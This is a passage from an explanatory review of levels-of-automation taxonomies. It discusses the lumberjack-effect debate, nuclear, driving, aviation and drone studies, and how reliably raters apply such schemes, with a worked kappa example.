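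The participants in 14 of the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study and design automation for nuclear power plants, examined the other four and found little sign of the trade-off. A dash in the table means the meta-analysis recorded no result.

| Study | Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
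| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Serving military personnel, on a task imagined for the future | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) | Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |

The correlations for routine performance in these four studies average 0.05, compared with 0.66 in the 12 studies of students that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict how people perform simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object to extending those predictions to complex work and criticise the meta-analysis for not warning against it.

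This is a fair criticism of how far the results apply, but the table has too little evidence to show that the trade-off disappears among professionals. Only one of the four studies has a result for performance after a breakdown, and a 0 means only that the researchers found no significant difference. Onnasch and colleagues also describe the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study as doing better with more automation when it worked and worse when it failed, but their table includes only the improvement.

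### The nuclear power plant study

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on crews of licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and behaviour. They followed realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

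More automation did not significantly change workload or worsen the crews' performance when something failed. Situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five criticisms:

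- **The wrong thing failed.** A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working.
- **The awareness test measured something else.** Operators judged which plant readings were important, but did not have to know what the readings were at the time.
- **The operators noticed a problem.** In their own ratings, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- **There may have been too few crews.** Each condition had eight.
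- **The study did not measure routine performance.** Without it, nobody could compare normal running with failure.

The first criticism is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect predicts trouble when the automation itself fails, and the experiment tested equipment faults instead. If the procedure system tells the crew to check a valve and the valve is stuck, a more automated system might help them find the fault sooner. If the system skips the check or goes blank, a crew that has relied on it must work out which steps remain.

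The criticism of the awareness test is also strong. An operator could know from experience of the plant alone that a valve's position matters, but has to follow events as they happen to know whether the valve is open or closed.

A study with few crews can easily miss a real effect. If eight crews each worked under two conditions, a standard test would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.2 standard deviations or more. That is a very large difference, and a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

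Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no logical reason to treat a null result as uninformative, and suspected that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. They may be right, but with only eight crews, the study could also have missed an effect that is not trivial. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

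The disagreement then turned to what counts as a failure of automation. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three types:

- An *elementary* failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- A *systemic* failure occurs when something that supports the automation goes wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic function that otherwise worked as designed.
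- A *breakdown in interaction* occurs when the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides which mode it is in.

They argued that experiments had concentrated almost entirely on elementary failures. Laboratory participants typically see the automation fail at random, so they can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. A professional may know that a particular sensor is unreliable in icy weather and watch it more closely then. This is a good reason to expect laboratories and workplaces to differ, although it does not show by how much.

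### Evidence from driving

Driving is easier to study than nuclear operations because experienced drivers are much easier to find. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers' workload and awareness, compared cruise control that keeps a set distance with automation that also steers. With either system, drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of the situation than when driving by hand. Drivers with the more automated system had more opportunity to turn to other tasks, because those using cruise control still had to attend to the road.

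The effect of the level of automation may therefore depend on what people do with the attention it frees. To predict drivers' awareness, a designer has to know how likely they are to look away, which depends partly on the display, the warnings and the length of the journey.

More recent studies of features that steer and control speed while the driver supervises have also produced conflicting results. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because some experiments had found an unsuitable level of workload with these features, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Results also differed on whether drivers looked away from the road more often. All these experiments studied one kind of driving automation, so the level alone cannot explain why their results differ.

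### Engineers who found levels unhelpful

Levels that predict performance poorly might still start a useful discussion about design, but some organisations that tried to use them this way decided against it.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The board considered the levels unhelpful for design because they drew attention to the computer instead of how it works with the operator, and because they led people to think that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission. A drone might fly a route with little supervision and then need close attention from several people when it found something important.

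The board suggested that designers consider how to divide decisions among the people involved, such as a pilot and a mission commander, and how that division should change during a mission. It also wanted them to examine the trade-offs of each choice. For instance, giving a drone more autonomy might reduce the pilot's work but make the drone's behaviour harder for the commander to anticipate.

Oil drilling engineers came to a similar conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, presented the 1978 and 1999 levels. The society's group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop found it useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman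 said the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

Silence at a workshop is weak evidence, since some people may have had no opinion or preferred not to speak. The engineers' verdict is more informative because they tried for a long time to use the levels. But neither they nor the Defense Science Board compared designs made with and without levels, so both cases show what experienced people thought of the levels but not how the levels affected the finished systems.

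### Refine the levels or replace them?

Kaber reopened the question in 2018 with an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which published replies from other researchers in the same issue. He acknowledged that experimental results were inconsistent, but thought the remedy was to describe each level in more detail, so that designers could look up its likely effects on performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and after a failure.

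He used the driving levels as an example. According to EE World Online, his version of level 3 gave the person a larger role than SAE's did, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. This would make the description of level 3 more useful to display designers, but it would also change which cars qualified.

Wickens also wanted to keep the levels, and argued that researchers should simplify the trade-off model in some respects and elaborate it in others. According to Kaber's later summary of this reply, the model has to account for abrupt changes in how people respond as automation increases. One suspected change comes at the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions.

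Mica Endsley considered the levels useful but too narrow. She proposed a broader model, called human–autonomy system oversight, in which how well people monitor and control a system depends on the level and on other factors, such as the design of the interface and how people interact with the automation. The model could therefore predict different effects for two conflict-detection tools at the same level if only one explained its warnings. NASA training slides on automation similarly state that greater transparency can reduce the problems that a high degree of automation causes when it fails.

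Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers should consider giving up the levels. They doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data for the detailed predictions that Kaber wanted. In 1985, Price had already written of the data needed for allocating functions: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

The amount of data required could be very large. Even if each of the four stages had only three levels, there would be 81 possible profiles. Testing 20 people on each would take 1,620 participants, and the results would apply to only one task. Researchers could manage with far fewer if most of the difference in performance came from crossing a single boundary, as Wickens' approach suggests. But there is little evidence for that boundary, and collecting more would require realistic failure tests, which have been scarce so far.

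Jamieson and Skraaning also thought that levels distracted designers from other questions. While planning a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represented them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. These questions fall outside what levels cover, so the lack of guidance does not show that levels give bad advice about dividing work between a person and a machine.

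In another reply, Sheridan doubted that dividing functions between people and automation could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to rely mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. A further reply, *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agrees with Kaber's article but argues that the field is falling behind the technology. It calls for richer models, more complex experiments and studies of people in their normal surroundings.

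### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson and his colleagues proposed that designers start by working out how the person and the machine depend on each other, rather than by deciding how much to automate. The two are interdependent if one needs the other's help, or could do the job better or more reliably with it. Johnson and his colleagues had earlier argued that function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation all relied on the idea of levels as a basis for deciding who should do what.

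Their method, *interdependence analysis*, breaks a job into small parts. For each part, designers record who could do it alone, who could do it with help and who could provide that help. They then decide what the interface must allow the person and the machine to tell each other. Three properties are particularly important:

- **Observability:** each can see enough of the other's condition and of what the other knows.
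- **Predictability:** each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate these properties with a walking robot that must choose where to step. Suppose the robot is about to cross a pile of rubble while an operator watches from a distance. It measures the ground with a laser and plans 12 steps, but the operator sees on camera that the seventh would land on a loose block.

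The interface provides observability by combining the laser measurements with the camera picture, so the operator can judge the ground. It provides predictability by displaying all 12 planned steps before the robot moves, so the operator knows that the robot is going to use the loose block. It provides directability by letting the operator drag the seventh footstep a few centimetres to one side, after which the robot adjusts the rest of its plan and keeps its own balance.

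A simplified analysis of this job might look like this:

| Part of the job | What the robot can do | What the operator can do | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the ground | Measure its shape precisely | Recognise that a block is loose | Measurements and camera picture in one view |
| Choose the steps | Plan a complete route quickly | Spot and correct a bad step | A preview of the steps, and a way to move each one |
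| Keep its balance | Make many corrections a second | React too slowly to help | A warning if the robot is unstable |

On the ten-level scale, the robot would be at level 5 if it waited for approval before walking. A robot that displayed only "Route ready" and an approval key would also be at level 5, but its operator could not see the problem, and even an operator who knew about it would have to reject the whole route. The two operators would have the same authority, but the second would be much less likely to use it well.

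The analysis therefore gives designers specific features to build, which a level number cannot do. But designers must already know the job in detail and what the person and the machine can do, and that information may not be available at the start of a project. The result is a long table for one job, so it would be of little use for comparing a drone with a car or writing a short legal definition.

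Designers can also use both approaches. Kaber recommends the older levels for the concept phase and places interdependence analysis mainly in testing and operation. He places the wider method that includes this analysis in detailed design as well. For the walking robot, designers might use the levels to decide that it should wait for approval, then use interdependence analysis to work out what the operator needs to see and change before approving.

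### A recent design exercise with levels

A project at the Dutch research organisation TNO used levels to design control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, adapted an eight-level NASA scheme, named each level and added diagrams showing what the person and the automation contribute. They hoped this would give designers, engineers, commanders and policymakers a common way to discuss responsibility.

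The team first built two versions of the screens, one for level 4 of this scheme and one for level 6. At level 4, called "task delegation", the automation proposes tasks and the operator chooses among them. At level 6, called "goal delegation", the operator sets goals and the automation chooses and carries out the tasks. The operator can intervene only after the tasks have begun. Two naval experts tried both versions in a scenario that started calmly and ended with an acute threat. Neither version was clearly better in every situation.

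The designers then built a third version with different levels for different stages. It gathers and interprets information mostly at level 6, but lets the operator see the unfiltered data. It performs routine manoeuvres automatically but involves the operator in safety-critical actions. Two more experts evaluated this version, and the team concluded that a mixture of levels suited the work better than a single level.

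The levels clearly helped this team generate and combine alternatives. The exercise is much weaker evidence that the levels led to a better system, because only four experts took part and no second team designed the same screens without levels. The experts' preferences also do not show how operators would perform if the automation failed.

The descriptions of level 4 still leave an important ambiguity about safety-critical actions. In one place, van Tuijn and colleagues write that the system performs them only after a person approves, which is management by consent. In another, they write that it may also proceed when the time for a veto runs out, which is management by exception. The scheme labels level 4 "in the loop" in both cases.

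## Can different people apply a taxonomy easily and understand it alike?

Two people can agree on a system's label and still disagree about what it requires of the person in charge. For example, two engineers might both classify a motorway feature as level 2 from its design documents, while the car's owner believes that level 2 means they can read a book. Researchers therefore need three separate tests:

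- Do trained raters put the same system in the same category?
- Can they do it with a reasonable amount of time and training?
- Do people who hear the label infer the right duties from it?

A taxonomy can pass one test and fail the others. For example, raters would immediately agree on how to apply a taxonomy with only one category, but nobody would learn anything from the label.

### Measuring agreement

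The simplest measure of agreement is the share of systems that two raters put in the same category. This overstates how reliable the ratings are, because raters who guessed would sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa, which Cihon and colleagues used for AI agents, does the same for three or more.

Suppose two raters sort 40 control-room functions into three categories. In "approve", the computer waits for the operator's consent. In "veto", it acts unless the operator objects, and in "inform", it acts and then tells the operator.

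| | Rater B: approve | Rater B: veto | Rater B: inform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: approve** | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| **Rater A: veto** | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| **Rater A: inform** | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | 15 | 14 | 11 | 40 |

The raters agree on 12 + 10 + 9 = 31 functions, so the observed agreement is 31/40 = 0.775.

The agreement expected by chance is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own total for each label but assigned the labels at random. Both would choose "approve" for 16/40 × 15/40 = 15% of functions, "veto" for about 11.4% and "inform" for about 7.6%, a total of about 34%.

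Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.775 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.66

Under a common guide, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial", but a stricter convention is to discount results below 0.67. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 functions. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.86.

The table is more useful than kappa for improving the taxonomy. Five of the nine disagreements are between "approve" and "veto". Perhaps these functions display an approval button but go ahead if nobody responds within a minute, and Rater A noticed the button while Rater B noticed the time limit. The Dutch team's description of level 4 for naval boats had the same ambiguity.

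A rule that classifies each function by what happens if the operator stays silent would settle such cases. If all five became "veto", the raters would agree on 36 functions and kappa would rise to 0.85. Merging "approve" and "veto" would also give agreement on 36, but kappa would be only 0.75, because chance agreement is higher with two categories. The merged category would not show whether the computer waits for the operator.

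A *weighted* kappa counts some disagreements more heavily than others. With quadratic weights, confusing "approve" with "inform" counts four times as much as confusing neighbouring categories, and kappa in the example becomes 0.71. These weights make sense only if the categories have an order.

The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. In *Beyond Training* (2026), which presents a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa for J3016 would treat its levels as ordered, although the standard describes them as nominal.

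Even a very high kappa does not show that the raters are right, because raters who misread a vague manual in the same way will agree on the wrong category.

### What agreement studies have found

Published tests of whether people agree when applying automation taxonomies are hard to find, at least among recent preprints, though human factors journals may contain more. Cihon and colleagues reported one of the few clear results, an overall kappa of 0.64 for ten AI applications.

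Another test had a worse result. For *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, a second coder independently classified ten of the systems. The two coders agreed on 90% of them for the release of artifacts but on only 50% for autonomy, so the survey treats autonomy as a coarse label. The 50% figure is imprecise because only ten systems were tested, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%.

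Two researchers agreed far more closely in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI. They sorted 67 developers' responses into levels of autonomy, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. But they were rating survey answers, and a working system is harder to rate because the rater first has to find out what it does.

Some new scales have had no such test. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a single rater scored six AI systems, including one they had developed, on seven dimensions. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and explains why each system did not receive the next higher score. These explanations let readers check the reasoning, but they don't show whether a second rater would have given the same scores.

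Raters may disagree because the instructions are incomplete. For *Reflective Computing* (2026), two coders independently scored 134 published systems using the same codebook. The researchers traced four systematic disagreements to decisions the codebook had left open. They had the disputed systems coded again but did not count this as a second test of agreement, because the second coder had already seen both sets of scores. To test a revised codebook properly, researchers need systems that the raters have not discussed.

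### How much work is reasonable?

The people who test a taxonomy often know it better than the people who will use it. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) gives an example from another field, a taxonomy of what app users want explained. Two specialists in software requirements reached a kappa of 0.61 when they classified reviews of a navigation app. Developers at the navigation company Graphmasters reached only 0.21 on one set of reviews and 0.004 on another.

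Merging the categories into broader ones raised the developers' accuracy from under 50% to between 54% and 72%, but agreement on the second set remained poor. Designers of automation taxonomies could also try merging categories, as long as the broader categories still separate the arrangements that matter to users.

Agreement figures also don't show how much work the ratings took. Coding the 134 systems for *Reflective Computing* took several sessions over six months, and the second coder had to find and analyse a published paper for each one. A fair test would record how long each rating took, how much training the raters needed and how often they asked for help. If each rating takes three minutes, one person can classify the 40 control room functions in two hours with a single list, but needs eight hours to rate each function separately on four stages.

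Tests of a working system take even more effort. Feng and colleagues proposed an assisted evaluation for AI agents in which a helper records each kind of involvement and an evaluator uses those records to assign a level. To save effort, they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects. This can underestimate an agent's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds with a consultant's feedback might also have succeeded with simple approvals. The evaluator would still need to test the next level up.

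Assigning a J3016 level takes much less effort, but only for someone who has the manufacturer's design documents. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Parker and colleagues in which inconsistent descriptions of automated features could prevent even researchers from identifying the right level. They also cite 2025 work by Richardson and colleagues that found similar confusion when people applied a ten-level scale to driving. A rater could apply a taxonomy correctly and still choose the wrong level because the published description of the feature was poor.

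### Do drivers infer the right duties?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab and the US organisation Consumer Reports tested drivers' understanding directly. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) compared the SAE labels with labels written for consumers.

They ran online surveys in July 2018 and analysed the answers of 292 experienced drivers, whose average age was over 60. Of these, 181 saw one of three sets of proposed labels and 111 saw the SAE labels. Each driver read a label and a definition for six types of automation. For each type, they ticked the tasks that they would still perform:

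- braking and accelerating
- steering
- monitoring the environment
- responding in an emergency
- none of these

A driver earned one point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank. Seppelt and colleagues then compared the best-scoring proposed label for each type with its SAE counterpart.

| Best proposed label | Average score out of 5 | SAE label | Which led to better answers? |
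|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention technology | 3.1 | No driving automation | SAE |
| Assisted driving | 3.5 | Driver assistance | Proposed |
| Supervised driving | 2.6 | Partial driving automation | No significant difference |
| Self-driving test vehicle | 2.5 | Conditional driving automation | Proposed |
| Conditional self-driving | 1.6 | High driving automation | SAE |
| Driverless | 3.1 | Full driving automation | No significant difference |

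The proposed labels did better on two types, worse on two and about the same on two, even though choosing the best of three sets gave them an advantage. After a strict correction for the six comparisons, the only significant differences are that "assisted driving" did better than its SAE counterpart and "conditional self-driving" did worse.

The drivers understood the types poorly overall. They averaged 2.77 points, while guessing by coin toss for each box would average 2.5. They did best on types near the two ends of the scale.

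The wording of the question may explain some of the apparent misunderstanding. "Conditional self-driving" describes a feature that does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, so the correct answer was that the driver performs none of the tasks. But the question did not specify that the feature was switched on, so drivers who pictured a whole journey could reasonably have answered that they would steer on the other roads.

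The level 3 comparison has a different problem, because the two groups were answering questions about different jobs, with different correct answers. A professional supervises the proposed "self-driving test vehicle", whereas a level 3 feature relies on an ordinary user to respond to a request. All the drivers also saw definitions, so the surveys cannot show what people would infer from a label alone, such as one heard in an advertisement.

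Seppelt and colleagues concluded that consumers might need only two labels: "driving" for technology that requires the person to stay engaged in some part of driving, and "riding" for technology designed to work without a driver in the vehicle. They also argued that the SAE levels leave out work that automation adds, such as checking the system, responding to its messages and deciding when to use it. The label "driving" would at least warn people that they still had duties.

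The study did not test the new pair of terms, "driving" and "riding". Level 3 fits them awkwardly, because the person may look away but must take over when asked. "Driving" is the cautious choice but does not tell the person when they may stop watching, while "riding" could lead them to fall asleep.

### Who uses the driving levels?

Kim and colleagues studied where people encounter the SAE levels and what they use them for. They held a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven experts from universities, research institutes, government bodies and the car industry. The experts worked in groups representing drivers, technology professionals and policymakers. The researchers also examined news coverage, advertising and owners' manuals.

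| Group | Where the levels are useful | What takes over when details matter |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Reading news about automated cars, comparing cars to buy | The manufacturer's name for each system |
| Manufacturers | Publicity, early discussions of what a new car should do | Specific features |
| Policymakers | Public education, early discussions of regulation | Specific features and requirements |

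All three groups start discussions with the levels and then switch to more specific terms. This makes sense for engineers and officials. An engineer, for example, needs a more precise description than "level 2" to build from, such as a system that steers within a lane up to a certain speed.

The switch is less helpful for drivers. Kim and colleagues looked at manuals for level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and found that they used the brand names and did not mention the levels. A buyer may therefore see "level 2" in a showroom but only "ProPilot" in the manual. Some suppliers also advertise "L2+", which suggests something close to level 3 although the driver must still supervise.

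The study shows how people might use the levels, but not how common each use is. No ordinary drivers took part in the workshop, so the experts had to speak for them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and entirely European.

They suggest a taxonomy with two layers, like biological classification, where most people need only the name of a group and specialists need the species. Experts would describe a system's capabilities and operating conditions separately from the person's role. The public would see a few modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Drivers might still confuse "assisted driving" with "supervised automation", and the AgeLab surveys suggest that the middle categories would need the most testing.

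### Airlines that gave up fixed levels

Professional training does not necessarily make a set of levels usable. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry, describes airlines that abandoned their simple hierarchies of cockpit automation after training pilots in them and using them in flight.

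The group found that airlines gave pilots very different instructions, even for the same type of aircraft. Some let pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate, while others required the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances.

Levels can also give poor guidance when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused crews to drop to the lowest level, switching off all the automatic flight systems and flying by hand until they understood the situation. The working group thought this could be too simplistic, because on some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on, so that the crew has one less thing to control.

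The working group also worried that policies about managing automation could distract pilots from managing the aircraft's path. For example, a pilot could be using the required level of automation while the aircraft was heading for the wrong altitude. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, later repeated the group's concern in its Recommendation 16-10.

The airlines' experience is good evidence that trained users found the levels a poor fit for their work. But the evidence comes from interviews, and the group did not report how many airlines changed their policies or whether their pilots made fewer mistakes afterwards.

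### Do the driving levels mislead people?

Canellas and Haga argue that car designers and regulators are repeating aviation's mistakes. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga think this puts too much of the blame on the driver. Their argument has four main steps:

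1. People are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, as decades of research have shown.
2. Level 2 gives drivers this task. It also expects them to know when the automation is unsuitable and to take over immediately.
3. Crashes at level 2 were therefore foreseeable. Under US law, a designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer failed to take.
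4. The levels hide this danger because they describe who does what and ignore how the driver and the car must work together.

To show that the levels themselves mislead people, researchers would need to compare drivers or designers who use them with similar people who do not.

Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance. Many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while driving, which suggests that owners misunderstand their role but does not show why. If their manuals were like those that Kim and colleagues examined, the owners would not have learned their duties from a level of automation.

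Brand names may cause more confusion than the level numbers do. Kim and colleagues cite research in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". In a European survey from before the first level 3 car went on sale there, 92% of consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car. Renaming "level 2" would do little to help a driver who had misunderstood the word "Autopilot".

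The numbers could also lead people to think that each level is a step towards the next. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, makes this argument in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). He notes that a driverless shuttle, which would count as level 4, was on sale before Tesla's level 2 Autopilot and used entirely different technology. In his view, the levels encourage people to see Autopilot as a primitive self-driving car, when it is an advanced form of driver assistance. He would put the two technologies in separate taxonomies, but he gives the levels only a small part of the blame for the public's confusion.

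### The case for a common vocabulary

Abandoning the levels would also cause problems. The aviation working group found no common terms for the elements and functions of the systems that control an aircraft's path. Even "automation" could mean different things within the same organisation. Similar confusion would arise with cars if every manufacturer used only its own names. A safety researcher comparing crashes would have to work out whether Autopilot, BlueCruise and ProPilot Assist required the same things of a driver. The label "Level 2" provides part of that information.

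Canellas and Haga benefit from this themselves when they say that all five fatal Tesla crashes they discuss involved level 2 automation, because readers can look up level 2 in a published standard. Without a shared category, it would be harder to argue that the crashes had a common cause.

A common vocabulary is valuable even if its categories are imperfect, because people who disagree can refer to the same definition. But SAE's definitions are for experts, and the surveys give little reason to expect drivers to learn their duties from them. Manufacturers could keep the level in the technical documents and have the car display "Watch the road at all times" or "You may look away, but be ready to take over". Researchers could test these instructions by telling some drivers the level, others the brand name and others the plain instruction, and checking who still watched the road.

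## How do you choose a taxonomy for a particular job?

A good way to choose a taxonomy is to test each candidate on pairs of systems that its users need to tell apart. For example, a company that wants to know who authorises a drone's changes of route can reject any taxonomy that gives the same label to a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't. The test has five steps:

1. Name the person who will use the labels and the decision they will use them for.
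2. List pairs of systems that this person should treat differently, and a few pairs that they should treat alike.
3. Classify every system on the list under each candidate taxonomy.
4. Ask several people to repeat the classification independently.
5. Discard or amend any taxonomy that merges a pair that should be separate, or that people apply differently.

Without the pairs that the user should treat alike, the most detailed taxonomy would automatically win. A taxonomy that gave every drone its own label would separate every pair, but nobody could use it to write one rule for similar drones.

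Whether to amend or discard a taxonomy depends on why it failed. If people disagree about where one category ends and another begins, clearer wording may be enough. If the taxonomy leaves out the property that separates two cases, the user needs a different taxonomy or a second label.

### How industries have done it

Developers and manufacturers have set levels of automation to fit their own industries, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). Industries have rarely adopted someone else's taxonomy unchanged.

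National Highways, which runs England's main roads, wanted a common way to describe how far heavy construction machines such as excavators could work without a person. The consultancy TRL reviewed other industries' schemes before writing one. TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework* rejects a single number like the levels used for automated driving, partly because vehicles with very different capabilities can get the same number. An airport bus on a fixed route and a taxi that can go anywhere in a city centre can both be at level 4, although the taxi needs far more capability.

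Construction gave TRL another reason to rate each stage of a task separately, because builders often add equipment to machines they already own. For example, a new sensor that gives an excavator's driver an up-to-date map of the ground automates more of the information work but none of the digging. TRL's profile can record that change because it gives a level to each of four stages: observe, understand, decide and act. TRL added a separate scale for who notices trouble and who takes over, and recommended always stating the conditions in which the machine can work.

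The four stages have 3, 4, 5 and 5 levels, which gives 300 possible profiles, but TRL rules some of them out because a person or computer can take part in a later stage only if they receive the necessary information. For example, if only the machine observes the site and it passes nothing on, a person cannot sensibly decide what it should do next. Designers can therefore use the profile as a simple check on a design as well as a description of it.

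In *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, Frohm, Lindström and colleagues (2008) began with a review and concluded that factories should rate physical and mental work separately, each on a seven-step scale. A worker who tightens bolts with a hydraulic driver while following a checklist is at step 4 for physical work and step 3 for mental work. A single scale would combine the two, even though a factory could replace the checklist and keep the same driver.

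At step 5 of the mental scale, called "supervision", the technology supervises the worker rather than the reverse. For example, it may sound an alarm to direct the worker's attention to the task. Anyone using the scale to describe human supervisors would have to rename that step.

One short scale works well for metro systems. Its five grades, 0 to 4, depend on who starts and stops the train, closes the doors and deals with disruption. TRL found that every grade was already in service. The scale doesn't need to describe the surroundings, because a metro train cannot leave its track, operators can keep other traffic away from it, and many modern stations have doors along the platform edge. But the top grade, "unattended", refers only to the train. Save notes in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* that people still monitor the line from a control centre when there is no driver.

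At Airbus, Ruscio and colleagues built a new framework because they found several faults in the old ones. For example, the old frameworks did not fully account for tasks that pass between person and machine during use. They also tried to make the levels easier to assign. An analyst first identifies which stages a task involves, then uses a decision tree and a set of questions to choose a level, or a range of levels, for each stage.

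The teams at TRL, in manufacturing and at Airbus all reviewed existing schemes, and then each created a new one. Each had sensible reasons, but every new scheme makes it harder for people in different industries to understand each other. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, instead adapted SAE's driving levels for drones, changing little except to add vertical movement to steering and speed. People who know the driving levels can learn this version in minutes, but it has the same gaps.

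### A drone that chooses its own detour

Suppose a drone carries blood samples from a clinic to a hospital laboratory. Its planner detects bad weather ahead, selects a new route and displays it to the operator on a weather map. The drone flies the new route after 20 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can change the settings that define bad weather. Once the drone has turned, the operator can order it to stop and hover but cannot edit the route.

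| Scheme | Label | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (2000 version) | 6 | The level doesn't show whether 20 seconds is long enough, or what the drone does after a veto |
| Stage profile (Ruscio and colleagues) | A3, B3, C3, D4 | The analyst has to judge whether the time for a veto is "adequate" |
| Consent or exception | Exception | The label leaves out what the operator knows about the weather |
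| Loop modes | On the loop | The same term covers an operator who can intervene only after the turn |
| User roles for AI agents | Between 4 (approver) and 5 (observer) | No role covers a veto, and the operator may not be the "user" |

The AI-agent roles fit worst, because they define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the clinic that ordered the delivery. The clinic's staff may see only a tracking page, so they are observers at most. The person with the veto works for the drone company and has no role in the scheme unless the analyst redefines "user".

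The stage profile fits best. Level C3 in the Airbus framework is a timed veto, and its definition includes a recommendation that designers specify what happens if the operator uses it. This is important for a drone because after a veto it might continue into the storm, hover until its battery runs low, or return to the clinic, and an operator with 20 seconds to decide needs to know which.

The code "C3" is ambiguous without the name of its framework. In the SESAR matrix for air traffic tools, C3 means the person must choose from the computer's options or ask for new ones. The drone is closer to that matrix's C4, where the system decides and informs the person, but C4 doesn't let the person veto the decision beforehand. An engineer who wrote only "C3" in a contract could therefore be promising either a human decision or an automatic one.

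Scales written for drones may be no better for this case. Clough, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published a scale in 2002 that puts onboard event-driven replanning at level 4 of 10, whether or not the operator has a veto, because the scale measures what the aircraft can do. The pilots' version of the driving levels depends on who detects hazards and who takes over after a failure, so a veto over the route doesn't change the level either. ISO's final draft, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, has six levels that divide roles between person and machine. A customer or regulator might require a drone company to use one of these scales, but the company would still need another way to record the veto.

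### Changing one feature at a time

The company can change one feature of the drone at a time to see which differences each scheme records. Each change creates a pair for step 2 of the procedure.

| Change | Ten levels | Stage profile | Consent or exception | Loop mode | User role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | A3, B3, C3, D4 | Exception | On | Between 4 and 5 |
| Silence means "hold" | 5 | A3, B3, C2, D4 | Consent | In | 4 |
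| The operator has 2 seconds, not 20 | 6 | A3, B3, C4, D4 | Exception | On | Between 4 and 5 |
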